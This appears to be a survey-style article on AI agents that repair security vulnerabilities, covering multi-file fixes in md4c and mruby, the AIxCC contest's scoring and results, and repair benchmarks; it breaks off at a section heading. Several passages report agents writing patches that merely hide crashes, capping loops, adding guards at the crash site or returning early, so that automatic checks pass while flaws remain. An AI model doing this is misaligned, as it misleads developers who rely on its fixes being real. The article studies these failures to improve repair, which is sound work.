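# Automated vulnerability repair by AI models across multiple files: capabilities, evaluations and open problems

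## Vulnerabilities, patches and fixes that span several files

Automated vulnerability repair uses software to correct security flaws in other software. A repair system starts from a report of a flaw, looks for the mistake that caused it, changes the source code and checks that the flaw is gone. Most current systems rely on large language models, the kind of AI that powers chatbots, and give the model tools to search a project's files, edit them, compile the program and run it. A model with such tools, called a repair agent, works in a loop and chooses each step based on the result of the last one.

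A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a security rule the software should enforce, such as the rule that a document from a stranger must not crash the program that opens it. Much of the research on repair deals with memory errors in C and C++, because programs in those languages manage memory by hand. The languages do not stop a program from reading past the end of a block of memory, or from reading uninitialised memory, which the program has not yet written to and which holds whatever bytes were there before. Python, JavaScript and Go mostly prevent such errors, and typical flaws in programs written in them involve logins or web pages that run an attacker's script.

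*PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng et al., 2025) reports that the US National Vulnerability Database published 40,009 new entries in 2024, 38% more than the year before, and that flaws now accumulate faster than people can patch them. It divides repair into three stages: finding where and why the flaw occurs, making the smallest possible change that removes it, and checking that the flaw no longer occurs and the program still works as intended.

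### How a flaw reaches the people who fix it

People find some flaws by reading the code. They find many others by fuzzing, which means running a program on very many generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. Fuzzing works best with a sanitizer, a tool that developers compile into a test version of a program. When the program misuses memory, the sanitizer immediately stops it and prints a report. An input or script that triggers a flaw is called a proof of concept, or PoC.

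A sanitizer report can be short. GCVE's *osv-2022-126* (2022) contains the main part of one from Google's fuzzing service for the Markdown parser md4c. It lists the failure as "Heap-buffer-overflow READ 1", meaning that the program read one byte outside a block of memory. It then gives the crash stack, a list of three functions beginning with the one that was running when the program failed. The root cause, the mistake that makes the flaw possible, may be in none of those functions.

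Once developers know of a flaw, they or the finder usually publish an advisory, a short notice listing the affected versions. It normally includes a CVE, a public identifier for one disclosed vulnerability. Developers often have the fix ready before the flaw becomes public. An out-of-bounds read in cmark-gfm, another Markdown parser, was reported on 10 November 2022, fixed in a private copy of the code the next day, and disclosed on 23 January 2023 (GitHub Security Lab, 2023).

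CVE-2021-30027 is an older flaw in md4c, a library that reads Markdown so that other programs can turn it into web pages. Markdown is a plain-text notation for formatted documents. OSV's *CVE-2021-30027* (2021), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, dates from 29 April 2021. It attributes the flaw to one function, `md_analyze_line`, which can use uninitialised memory when it reads a malformed document. The severity is 5.5 out of 10 because the flaw can stop the program but neither exposes nor alters data. GitHub's advisory, preserved in CIRCL's *GHSA-9whf-9v4j-38v8* (2022), classifies the flaw under CWE-908, the entry for use of an uninitialised resource in a public catalogue of programming mistakes.

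Software distributors then had to ship the fix. Salvatore Bonaccorso opened a Debian bug on the day the CVE appeared, with links to the developers' own issue and the change that fixed it (*Bug#987799*, 2021). Four days later, on 3 May, Patrick Franz closed the bug with a new package that added that single change to the version Debian already shipped. By comparison, *AgenticRepair* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the median time from disclosure to a deployed patch often exceeds 70 days.

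A repair agent normally gets less information than this. Fu and colleagues test their agent on 300 past flaws in C and C++. For each flaw, it receives a written description with a median length of about 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and a sanitizer report of about 1,200 tokens. Neither has to name the file that contains the mistake.

### One flaw, three edits

A patch is a set of code changes offered as a fix. Programmers exchange patches as diffs, which show only the changed lines and a little of the code around them. A diff names each file and groups its changes into one or more hunks, each a contiguous block of changed lines. A minus sign marks a deleted line and a plus sign an added one. Each hunk opens with a header that gives its position. For example, CentOS distributes a patch for the documentation tool doxygen with the header `-661,6 +661,11`, which means that the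 hunk starts at line 661 and that six lines of the old file become eleven. This hunk is the whole patch, and its five new lines make a function return early if it has run out of text.

The patch for CVE-2021-30027 that Fu and colleagues describe is harder to take in at a glance. Put into the form of a diff, with the surrounding code left out, it has three hunks in two files:

```diff
--- a/src/md4c.c
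+++ b/src/md4c.c
@@ -280 +280 @@
-#define CH(off)  (ctx->text[(off)])
+#define CH(off)  (((off) < ctx->size) ? (ctx->text[(off)]) : _T('\0'))
@@ start of md_analyze_line() @@
+    *line = (MD_LINE_ANALYSIS) { 0 };
--- a/md2html/md2html.c
+++ b/md2html/md2html.c
@@ -69 +69 @@
-    buf->data = malloc(buf->asize);
+    buf->data = calloc(1, buf->asize);
```

The parser uses the shorthand `CH(off)` to read the character at position `off` in the document. The old definition reads the character without checking that the position is inside the document, and the parser sometimes tests the position just after the last character. The new definition checks the position against the document's size and returns a zero character if the position is outside.

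`MD_LINE_ANALYSIS`, in the second hunk, is a record that stores the parser's analysis of one line of the document. Two of its fields, the line's type and a number that goes with it, each take up half of the same machine word. To write one half, the processor reads the whole word, changes that half and writes the word back. Without the patch, the parser doesn't clear the record before first using it, so the processor also reads leftover bits in the other half. The added line sets the whole record to zero before the parser uses it.

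The last edit is in a different program, `md2html`, a small command-line tool that comes with the library. It loads a document into memory and passes it to the parser. It reserves that memory with `malloc`, which leaves the old contents in place, so the space between the end of the document and the end of the block holds leftover data. According to Fu and colleagues, the bytes that cause the failure come from this space. The edit replaces `malloc` with `calloc`, which fills the block with zeros.

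None of the three edits is enough alone. If a developer only swaps `malloc` for `calloc`, the parser still reads beyond the end of the document, though it finds a zero there when `md2html` is the caller. The swap does nothing for other programs that use MD4C, because they prepare their own memory. Developers link their programs against the library or copy its source files into their own code, as MD4C's instructions describe, and the Qt toolkit ships a copy. Clearing the record doesn't prevent the stray read, and adding only the check to `CH` leaves the leftover bits in the record.

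The two edits in `md4c.c` provide most of the protection, though. Once `CH` checks positions, the parser can no longer reach the garbage in `md2html`'s memory through it, and `calloc` becomes a backup.

The developers never made the two-file fix. OSV's fingerprints of the code their commit changed cover one function, `md_analyze_line` in `md4c.c`. The library's later source, Mitáš's *MD4C*, suggests how they fixed the bug. It still defines `CH` without a check, but compares the position with the document's size just before individual reads. In the older copy from Qt, the tests for a heading, a code block, raw HTML and a table underline read a character without this comparison, as does a loop that skips spaces after a checkbox. The later source has the comparison in all five places, though some may have come from other commits. It also gives the record's two fields a full word each, so writing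 one no longer involves the other.

The flaw therefore has at least two reasonable repairs. One changes a central definition once, which adds a comparison to every character the parser fetches that way, and also edits a second file as a precaution. The other leaves the fast path alone and repeats a small check wherever the position might be out of range, at the risk of missing a place. Fu and colleagues use the case to show that vulnerabilities cross file boundaries. The explanation of this failure does span files, but whether the patch does too depends on who writes it.

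### Three things that "multi-file" can mean

Research on repair uses "multi-file" loosely, and the md4c case shows why the term's meanings need to be separated. It helps to distinguish sites, the places in the code that must change to fix the vulnerability, from the places someone must read to understand it.

With *spread evidence*, the clues are in several files but one edit is enough. The stray read in md4c is an example. Tracing the odd bytes to their source requires opening `md2html.c`, but changing one line of `md4c.c` stops the read. The difficulty is in the search, though the finished patch looks as simple as any other one-line fix. An agent that looks only at the file where the program failed may never learn what went wrong, or may suppress the failure there without fixing its cause.

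*Spread edits* change several files, as in the patch of Fu and colleagues. They are often needed when a function requires an extra piece of information, such as the length of a buffer, and every file that calls the function has to supply it. Besides diagnosing the vulnerability correctly, the agent must find all the callers and keep the edits consistent. An incomplete change may not compile.

*Repeated sites* are several places in one file that need the same change. In the cmark-gfm advisory, for example, two array accesses five lines apart in one function both lack a proper bounds check. Fu and colleagues also discuss a flaw in the PHP engine, which can wrap a function in an object called a closure. Two separate routines build closures, and both stored a pointer to the function's name without taking shared ownership of it. The engine then released the name, and released it again when it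 later destroyed the closure. The correct patch makes the same small change in both routines, so that each closure holds its own reference to the name.

If an agent had changed only the routine that appears in the crash report, the PoC would have stopped working, but the other routine would still build faulty closures. That other routine is a sibling path, another way through the code with the same root cause as the reported one. A single-site fix changes one place in the code, usually where the failure showed up. A whole-issue repair closes the vulnerability on every path that reaches it and preserves the behaviour that users rely on. One edit is enough for a whole-issue repair of some flaws, but not of the PHP flaw, even though the PHP patch would rank among the easy ones by number of files changed.

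File counts can also overstate how widely a fix is spread. *Patch 8.2.4009* (brammool, 2022) corrected a one-byte read past the end of a line in the text editor Vim. The commit changed four files, but the check it describes is a single condition added to one of them. Wei and colleagues found that developers' patches often mix the security fix with unrelated work such as tidying the code, and they separated the two by hand before using such patches as a standard. Without that step, a fix in one place can be mistaken for a multi-file repair.

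The three situations can also occur together. The evidence for the developers' md4c fix was in two files, but the edits were in one function, quite possibly at several sites.

### From single functions to whole repositories

Repair tools of the past decade or so differ mainly in how much of the program they could process. Early systems, as Wei and colleagues recount, filled in templates of known fixes, searched through possible edits, or worked out the condition a correct program must satisfy and generated code to enforce it. They had partial success, but the templates could not produce fixes that nobody had written down. Later, VRepair and VulRepair further trained small language models on past fixes to take one vulnerable function as text and return a corrected version. These models accepted only short inputs, and one given `md_analyze_line` would have had no information about `md2html.c`.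 Larger models, whether prompted directly or trained further, mostly still worked on one function in a single file. Agents such as RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and SWE-agent could search a whole repository, edit any file and run the tests, but they were designed for ordinary bugs, and Fu and colleagues argue that security flaws need more context than such agents collect. Their own system, AgenticRepair, therefore uses separate agents to study the code's structure, run-time behaviour and history before another agent writes the patch.

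## Systems that find and fix flaws without human help: the AI Cyber Challenge

In the md4c case, people found, described and fixed the flaw. Several teams have since built systems that do all of this without human help. One part of the system searches for flaws, and another repairs the ones it finds. The repair part depends on the output of the search, which varies a good deal.

### What discovery hands to repair

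The most useful thing to give a patching agent is a PoC with its sanitizer report. The agent can rerun the PoC after each attempted patch to see whether the failure is gone, and the crash stack gives it a place to start reading. Both can mislead, because the root cause may lie outside the crash stack, and a patch that stops the PoC may leave a related code path vulnerable, as in the PHP flaw.

Some failures provide much less information. If an input sends a program into an endless loop, the fuzzer stops the program after a time limit, and the report shows little more than where the program was at that moment.

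Static analysers look for suspicious patterns in source code without running it. An alert typically gives a file, a range of lines and the suspected type of mistake, and it may be a false alarm. The agent must decide whether the flaw exists before fixing anything, and it has no failing input to test the fix with.

An agent may get only a written description of a flaw, such as a security advisory. In *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark of 1,507 past vulnerabilities, agents receive a description and the unpatched code and must write a proof of concept (PoC) that triggers the flaw. A repair agent given only a description has to write a PoC first or patch the code without having reproduced the flaw.

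### The contest and its planted flaws

The best-documented test of such systems is the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the finalists' code and the organisers' records. Members of the winning team led the study, with staff of the company that organised the contest and members of two other finalist teams.

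Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in summer 2025. Their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, each with a budget of $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language-model use. The organisers sent them 48 scored challenges from 24 open-source projects, including the download tool curl, the network analyser Wireshark and the PDF library PDFBox. The challenges contained 63 vulnerabilities, 40 in C and 23 in Java.

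In 16 challenges, a flaw could be anywhere in the code. In the other 32, the system also received a recent change to the code and had to find flaws that the change introduced or exposed. The flaw could be outside the changed code. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gives the example of a new configuration setting that switches on old, faulty code.

The organisers wrote most of the flaws themselves so that models could not recall the fixes from training. This made the test cleaner but probably easier. *AIxCC curl details* (2025), a blog post by curl's lead developer, describes the flaws added to that project. Three of them are nearly identical null-pointer errors in code for a made-up network protocol, and the developer thought that many current tools would find the whole set. The developer had not looked closely at the other projects, which may have been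 harder.

### How teams earned points

A patch was worth up to 6 points, a PoC up to 2, and a correct verdict on a static-analysis alert up to 1. These values fell steadily over the course of each challenge, reaching half at the deadline.

Teams could also submit a bundle, a statement that certain PoCs, patches or alerts concerned the same flaw. A correct bundle earned half the combined value of its PoC and patch, plus up to 3 points for linking them to an alert. The maximum was 0.5 × (2 + 6) + 3 = 7 points. A bundle with a wrong pairing lost the points it would otherwise have gained.

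Finally, the organisers multiplied a team's total on each challenge by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team lost almost nothing at 90% accuracy, 6% of its points at 50%, and 13% at 40%. If a system with five accurate submissions on a challenge added a speculative patch that was wrong, *r* would fall to 5/6 and the total would shrink by less than 0.1%. If the patch was right, the team would gain up to 6 points. An otherwise careful system therefore risked little by guessing, although a wrong patch might matter more to a developer who had to read it.

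The conditions for earning patch points were stricter. A patch had to compile, pass the project's functional tests and stop every PoC for that flaw that any team or the organisers had produced. This came closer to testing whole-issue repair than a single PoC would, because a patch that closed one path failed if a different team had found another path to the same flaw. Paths that nobody found were not tested. DARPA also ruled out "Superman" defences, such as fixing a double release of memory by deleting every call that releases memory.

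The seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 37% and patched 25%. Patches in the final took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and patched 11 of them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 found and 12 patched.

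Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for Trail of Bits and 210.7 for Theori. The margin is poor evidence of skill at repair. The Trail of Bits and Theori systems largely stopped scoring partway through, probably because a Wireshark challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space. Another team lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission code. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reliability accounts for most of the gap in scores.

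### How the systems wrote and checked patches

All seven systems wrote a patch, tested it, and fed any failure into the next attempt. Each gave its model the crash report and tools for searching the code. Four worked out the root cause in a separate step before a model wrote the patch. Every system compiled the patched program and ran the PoC again, and six also ran the project's own tests. A patch that passes whatever checks are available is called plausible, whether or not it is correct.

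Some teams added further checks. Three asked a language model to judge whether certain patches fixed the flaw. Two briefly fuzzed the patched program to look for paths the patch had missed, one for 25 seconds and the other for five minutes. Before submission, several tested each patch against more PoCs than they had used while writing it.

*PatchIsland* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning team's patching system, which combined several agents. Some agents quickly produced patches that removed the faulty function or returned from it early, and such patches often pass when a project has few tests. The team therefore prioritized the agents that were more likely to write correct patches.

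The system also used its patches to sort crashes. It ran each new PoC against its existing patches and treated the crash as a duplicate if one of them stopped it. If a new patch also stopped every crash that an older one had handled, the system merged the two. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce one sprawling patch for several flaws. In the final, the system patched 31 of 43 vulnerabilities.

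Zhang and colleagues give the accuracy of each team's patches, leaving out duplicates:

| Team | Patches counted | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 79.2% |
| Theori | 63 | 31.7% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 23.3% |
| Shellphish | 11 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 33.3% |

In total, 99 of 202 patches were correct. Theori and Fuzzing Brain had low rates mostly because they submitted bursts of bad patches on one or two challenges. Shellphish's patches were all correct, but the team submitted only 11, after strict filtering. Team Atlanta's rate is probably the best guide to what a careful system could do in 2025, and about one in six of its patches was wrong.

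### Plausible patches that were wrong

Zhang and colleagues also tested how many of the flaws ordinary agents could fix under good conditions. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent taken from Team Atlanta's system. Both ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the teams could have used in the contest. The agents received a PoC, a sanitizer report and a crash stack for each flaw, so they did not have to find the flaws. Each agent had three runs per flaw, with up to three patches per run. Two experts read the patches that passed the automatic checks.

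Claude Code produced plausible patches, meaning ones that passed the automatic checks, for 53 of the 63 flaws (84%), and MultiRetrieval did so for 57 (90%). The experts judged 33 of Claude Code's patches correct (52% of the flaws) and 31 of MultiRetrieval's (49%), so Claude Code did slightly better after review.

Many wrong patches stopped the failure without fixing its cause, especially when the two were far apart in the code. For several infinite loops in Java programs, agents capped the number of iterations instead of correcting the mistake that kept the loop running. In systemd and libexif, a memory function shared by several callers left a stale pointer behind. Agents handled the pointer in the calling code instead of fixing the function, which left other callers unprotected.

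The web-server library Mongoose combines its source files into one large file for compilation. Markers in the combined file attribute each line to its original file, so the sanitizer reports listed the original files. Agents patched those but missed the combined file, although fixing the flaw required consistent changes in both places.

Other patches fixed the flaw but changed what the program did. One for the image library libavif produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures because it mishandled neighbouring pixels that the colour conversion depends on. Another, for a Java archive library, rewrote relative links as absolute ones when it only had to check where they led. A few patches added new bugs, including a memory leak. The projects' tests did not catch any of these problems.

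The contest systems correctly fixed 16 flaws that the two agents could not, which suggests that the extra checks and tools helped. Seven of the Java flaws were not fixed by any system or either agent. Four of these were endless loops and one crashed the Java runtime, so their reports gave almost no information about where to look. Many of the flaws that the simple agents did fix needed only a bounds check, a null check or the deletion of an obvious backdoor.

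### Patches without a PoC

Three systems also tried to patch suspected flaws for which they had no PoC. To limit the risk, their teams delayed submitting these patches. Theori's system held them back for at least 45 minutes and took into account its earlier success with PoC-based patches, while Lacrosse's submitted them only half an hour before the deadline. In its account of the final, Team Atlanta credits Theori with three correct patches made by static analysis alone. Team Atlanta's system could do the same, but the team decided against it after tests on an internal benchmark.

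It is hard to say how much the practice lowered scores. Theori lost 16.3 points to the accuracy multiplier and finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, so it would have placed second without the penalty. But Zhang and colleagues suspect that much of Theori's inaccuracy came from a separate problem, generating patches in parallel without removing duplicates.

Results were more encouraging for the network proxy shadowsocks. Its five planted flaws were the same mistake, a write past the end of a buffer, repeated in a long function that parses JSON. Three systems fixed flaws there for which they had no PoC, although two of them never set out to patch without one. They had a PoC for some of the overflows, recognised the pattern and corrected every instance together. This is whole-issue repair of repeated sites, but the conditions were favourable because all the sites were in one function, which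 an agent would probably have open anyway.

### After the contest

DARPA then offered the finalists prizes for fixing real software. By March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Linux, Android and SQLite, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The teams had to adapt their systems for this work, for instance to write reports for people and not just data for a scoring program. The contest versions also depended on large cloud accounts. *OSS-CRS* (2026) describes a platform that runs such systems on local machines and lets them exchange PoCs and patches.

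Members of the winning team also tested newer models on the 63 contest flaws. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) covers ten combinations of four agent programs and five models, all current in February 2026. Each agent received the code, a PoC and the crash log. It had up to three attempts per flaw and received error messages after each failure. The team then read all 630 resulting patches.

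The best combinations of model and agent program correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws and the weakest about 36, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier study. The comparison probably understates the progress, because Claude Code's figure pools three runs per flaw and each new combination had only one. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent program. Nobody appears to have published a rerun with the stronger models released since.

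About 80% of plausible patches from the best combinations were correct, compared with about 60% from the weakest. Dividing the number of correct patches by these rates gives about 56 plausible patches for the best and 60 for the weakest. The figures are rounded, so the difference means little, but automatic checks would evidently not have shown which agents were better.

Team Atlanta sorted the 145 plausible but wrong patches by cause, with some in more than one group:

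- 55 changed or broke normal behaviour, for example with an early return that skipped later steps.
- 38 treated the symptom, for example by enlarging a buffer and leaving the off-by-one error that overran it.
- 28 had the right idea but too weak a check.
- 15 relied on an unsuitable function or type, such as a Wireshark function that returns a length taken from the packet, which an attacker controls.
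- 15 used the wrong kind of defence. In the logging library Log4j, many agents allowed a list of approved protocols for remote lookups when the right fix was to switch the lookups off.
- 4 divided the reviewers.

The team also asked a model to choose among the plausible patches that different agents had written for a flaw. The model was not told which patches were correct, but its choices generally matched or beat the best single agent's results. Choosing from three candidates worked about as well as choosing from ten. Team Atlanta's explanation is that a patch that only hides a crash is easier to recognise next to one that fixes the cause.

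### From unknown flaw to patch in one run

The contest covers only 63 flaws. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, tested the whole chain on 920 past memory flaws from 139 projects, mostly in C and C++. In the patch-only setting, the agent receives a PoC and a crash log. In the end-to-end setting it receives only the code, and must find a flaw, write a PoC for it and patch it. Each run had a limit of 90 minutes and, except in one test, $10. The table shows the percentage of tasks that passed at each stage:

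| Model | Patch-only | End-to-end: PoC works | Patch also passes checks | Patch also stops the original PoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1 | 39.7 | 37.9 | 15.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8 | 66.3 | 62.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0 | 47.4 | 43.8 | 20.5 |

Progress was fast here too. GPT-5.2-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored 58.5% on patch-only tasks in an initial set of 615.

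Shi and colleagues conclude that finding flaws is now the bottleneck, much more than fixing them. Consistent with this, GPT-5.4 produced a passing patch 97% of the time once it had a working PoC of its own. That rate overstates its repair ability, though, because an agent that picks its own flaw is likely to pick one it understands, and its patch only has to stop the PoC it wrote itself.

The last column adds the PoC from the original bug report, and most patches do not stop it. Often the agent had found a different flaw, which Shi and colleagues reasonably count as a success. But they also note that one root cause can produce several failures, and in those cases the agent may have fixed one and left the reported one unfixed.

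The patch-only scores rest entirely on automatic checks, so they are comparable with the 84% that Claude Code reached on the contest flaws before the experts read its patches. Nobody has established how far a similar review would lower them. The median reference patch, the developers' own fix that the benchmark treats as correct, changes seven lines in one file, although the largest changes 29 files. Shi and colleagues found that a small fraction of the patches the benchmark counted as successful only added a guard where the sanitizer had reported the crash and left the underlying mistake in place.

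## Finding the cause when the failure shows up elsewhere in the code

Localisation is the step in which a repair agent decides where to edit. It usually starts from the crash stack, which lists the function that failed and its chain of callers. A function that returned before the crash is not on the list, even if it contains the bug.

### How often the fix is on the crash stack

In *RootSink*, Sijwali, Lakshmanan and colleagues (2026) reran 1,954 past crashes in C and C++ programs, on both the vulnerable and the fixed versions. In half of them, the developers' fix did not touch the file containing the function that crashed. Outside the Linux kernel, though, 79% of fixes changed at least one file on the crash stack.

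The team also looked for the exact place that mattered. They applied each hunk of a developers' fix on its own, smallest first, rebuilt the program and reran the PoC. If one hunk alone stopped the crash, they recorded where it was. For 1,162 such hunks the positions were:

| Position of the hunk | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within five lines of the crash | 234 | 20% |
| Elsewhere in the function that crashed | 209 | 18% |
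| In a function further up the crash stack | 306 | 26% |
| Not on the crash stack | 413 | 36% |

An agent that read only the functions on the stack would see the right place in about two-thirds of cases. This estimate is rough because a hunk next to the crash may only guard against the symptom, and the sample leaves out every flaw for which no single hunk was enough. Two team members who had not built the dataset, neither of them a security specialist, reviewed 53 of the recorded hunks. One judged that 68% were at the real mistake, and the other judged that 92% were.

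### Why the type of flaw matters

The crash stack works well for finding the cause of many buffer overflows. In pjsip, a communications library, each part of a network message includes its own length. The decoder checks that length against the bytes remaining but does not count a four-byte header. A copying function three calls deeper then reads past the end of the buffer. The decoder has not yet returned when the program fails, so it is on the stack, and an agent that reads up from the crash will come to the faulty check.

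A use after free is harder to trace. The program releases a block of memory, keeps a pointer to it and uses the pointer later, often after the function that released the memory has returned. Sanitizers partly make up for this by also printing the stack from the moment of release, but the mistake may be in neither place. In the PHP flaw, for instance, the release was correct, and the fault was in the two routines that build closures.

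Missing initialisation has the same problem. MemorySanitizer, which detects it, can report where the program allocated the uninitialised memory. In md4c, `md2html` had allocated that memory, but the developers fixed the bug in the parser. Sijwali and colleagues had their two reviewers examine 51 locations that sanitizers had reported as the origin of a use after free or an uninitialised read. One reviewer judged only 8% of them to be the mistake, and the other 14%.

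An authorisation error usually produces no crash stack. A web shop can show one customer another customer's invoices without crashing, and Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Knowledge-Enhanced Agentic Vulnerability Repair* that sanitizer reports exist only for memory-safety flaws. The agent has to work out from the code who should be allowed to do what, and then find where the code fails to enforce those rules.

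*SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how hard repair is when the agent isn't told where the flaw is. It contains 353 artificial projects in six programming languages, with flaws of 151 types. Agents received the project and its specification, but no location and no security test. The best agent tested repaired 28.33%. This figure combines failures to find a flaw with failures to fix it, and the team designed the tasks to be difficult, so it isn't comparable with scores for repairing crashes.

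### A compiler mistake that fails in the virtual machine

CVE-2022-1276 is a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. mruby's compiler translates Ruby text into bytecode, a list of simple instructions, which a virtual machine then carries out. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the flaw through both steps.

The compiler and the virtual machine must use the same layout for a function's arguments. If there are 14 or fewer, the compiler puts each one in its own register, a numbered storage slot. Otherwise, it packs them all into an array and puts the array in one register. The virtual machine uses the number of arguments to choose which layout to read.

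The compiler fails to pack the arguments of some assignments when it should, such as one that replaces part of a string. The value being assigned takes up one slot, and any keyword arguments, which the programmer passes by name, together take up another. With keyword arguments, 13 ordinary arguments therefore bring the total to 15, so the compiler should pack them. One line of its function `gen_assignment` correctly sets the limit to 13 in this case, but a later line compares the number of arguments with 14, which is the right limit only when there are no keyword arguments. With exactly 13, the compiler leaves the arguments unpacked.

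The virtual machine then reads a count of 15, which indicates an array. Its function `mrb_get_args` treats the contents of the first register as the address of an array, although the register may hold an ordinary value such as a number, and reads memory it should not. The sanitizer stops the program there. No compiler function is on the crash stack because the compiler finished long before. The public description doesn't help locate the cause either, since *CVE-2022-1276 Detail*, the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes the flaw as an out-of-bounds read in `mrb_get_args`.

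The developers fixed the packing condition in the compiler. The fingerprints of their change in OSV's *CVE-2022-1276* cover `gen_assignment` in `codegen.c`. The repair agent instead edited the virtual machine, adding a check that the value in the register is an array before it is read as one.

The PoC no longer crashes because the new check rejects its value. But the compiler still produces the wrong bytecode, and the agent added the check to only one of several routines that read arguments. A similar assignment to part of an array still causes an out-of-bounds read through another path.

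The patch also leaves an error that causes no crash. If the first argument is itself an array, it passes the check. The virtual machine then unpacks it as if it were the complete list of arguments, and the program continues with the wrong data. A sanitizer can't detect this, because every read is now from valid memory. Correcting the compiler fixes both problems.

Shen and colleagues found the same pattern across SEC-bench, the set of 300 past C and C++ flaws that Fu and colleagues also used. They ran OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Its patches passed in 97.3% of the tasks, and 81% of them changed a function on the crash stack. In the 92 tasks where the developers' fix was outside the crash stack, 64% of the agent's patches still changed a function on the stack and stopped the PoC.

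Some of those patches may be good, since a check close to the failure is sometimes the right fix, and the md4c flaw had two reasonable repairs. *From Finding to Fixing* (Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026) compared successful patches for the same ordinary bugs and found that they changed different lines in roughly four cases out of ten. But the mruby patch and the developers' fix both pass a test that only reruns the PoC, so Shen and colleagues built their benchmark entirely from flaws whose fixes lie outside the crash stack.

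### Finding the right place and then losing it

An agent can also look at the right code but edit something else. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) ran an earlier repair agent, PatchAgent, ten times on each bug and studied the 24 bugs it never fixed. PatchAgent starts from the sanitizer report and reads the source code, but the only information it gets from the running program is the crash stack.

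In 9 of the 24 cases, the model never found or examined the place where the developers had made their fix. In another 9, it examined the correct line but edited a different place. By then it had also read long chains of calls and unrelated files, and Wang and colleagues attribute the wrong edits to this extra material. In the remaining 6, it stayed on the correct line, but its patches didn't compile or didn't stop the crash. The sample is small, and the analysis counts only the developers' location as correct. Still, better search alone would have helped with at most 9 of the 24 cases.

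Heavier program analysis can also fail. LoopRepair, another repair system, uses symbolic execution, which follows a program with algebraic symbols in place of some input values to work out how the input affects each step. It could not process any of the 24 programs. Cao and colleagues describe a case where it did run, on a flaw in the audio library audiofile. Its localisation marked 14 places as suspicious, but only one was the actual mistake, a length check that compilers remove from release versions of the program. The other 13 were spread over six files.

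Wang and colleagues' own system, Kumushi, is designed to give the model a short list of relevant functions before the model starts to edit. It builds the list in two stages.

Kumushi first collects candidate functions. A fuzzer generates variants of the original proof-of-concept input for up to 12 hours and keeps those that still crash the program. Kumushi records every function that runs on these variants. Because the variants tend to reach the same mistake by different routes, the recorded functions include some that a single crash stack would miss. Kumushi then adds functions that CodeQL, a static analysis tool, connects to the crash, for example because they read or write the same variables.

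It then scores the candidates by type of flaw. For a use after free, being on the stack from the moment of release counts for more (0.90) than being on the crash stack (0.85). For a null-pointer error, the crash stack counts for most. Evidence from related sources, such as the release and allocation stacks, forms one family with a maximum score, so that two versions of the same clue don't count twice. If *s₁*, *s₂* and so on are the scores from each family, the total is

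*s* = 1 − (1 − *s₁*)(1 − *s₂*)…

In a worked example, a function that appears on the crash, release and allocation stacks scores 1 − (0.15 × 0.05) = 0.9925. A function that appears only on the release and allocation stacks scores at most 0.95, and one only on the crash stack scores 0.85. Kumushi gives the model the source code of the 20 best candidates, favoring variety among files. The model then writes a patch, and the system compiles it, reruns the PoC and runs the project's tests.

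Wang and colleagues compared the systems, all using GPT-5.2, on 178 bugs in 30 C and C++ projects. A patch counted as plausible if it also stopped every crashing variant produced by 12 hours of fuzzing. Kumushi produced plausible patches for 85.4% of the bugs, Codex for 86.0%, PatchAgent for 71.9% and LoopRepair for 2.2%.

Kumushi and Codex are level on this measure, so graduate students in software security, three per bug, reviewed the patches without knowing which system had written them. They judged that 84.9% of Kumushi's plausible patches fixed the root cause, against 77.8% of Codex's, a difference that could be due to chance. Stronger evidence comes from the 144 bugs for which both had a plausible patch, where the reviewers preferred Kumushi's 68 times and Codex's 39 times, and called 37 ties (p = 0.0065).

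It is less clear how much of this advantage comes from localisation, because Kumushi's instructions also contained guidelines for writing good fixes, which Codex did not receive. Kumushi cost $4.02 per bug on average, against $0.86 for Codex, and its patches more often contained unrelated changes.

One case does look like a gain from localisation. The audio library libsndfile used the block size stated in a malformed file without checking it and wrote past the end of a buffer. Codex noted the missing check but, after reading more code, put its guards in the loop where the program had crashed. Kumushi's list began with the function that first reads the block size, and its patch rejected the bad value there.

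The results were reversed on a second mruby flaw. The compiler replaced a two-byte instruction with a three-byte one after it had already set the destination of a jump, so the jump landed in the middle of an instruction. As in CVE-2022-1276, the program failed later, in the virtual machine. Kumushi found nothing linking the crash to the faulty compiler function, because static analysis can't follow data through the bytecode and because compiler functions appear in every run. It added a check in the virtual machine instead. Codex wrote a small tool to print the bytecode in readable form, saw that the jump was off by one byte, and corrected the compiler. Any method that starts from the crash will probably have this problem, but an agent that can write its own diagnostic tools has a way around it.

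### Three kinds of context in AgenticRepair

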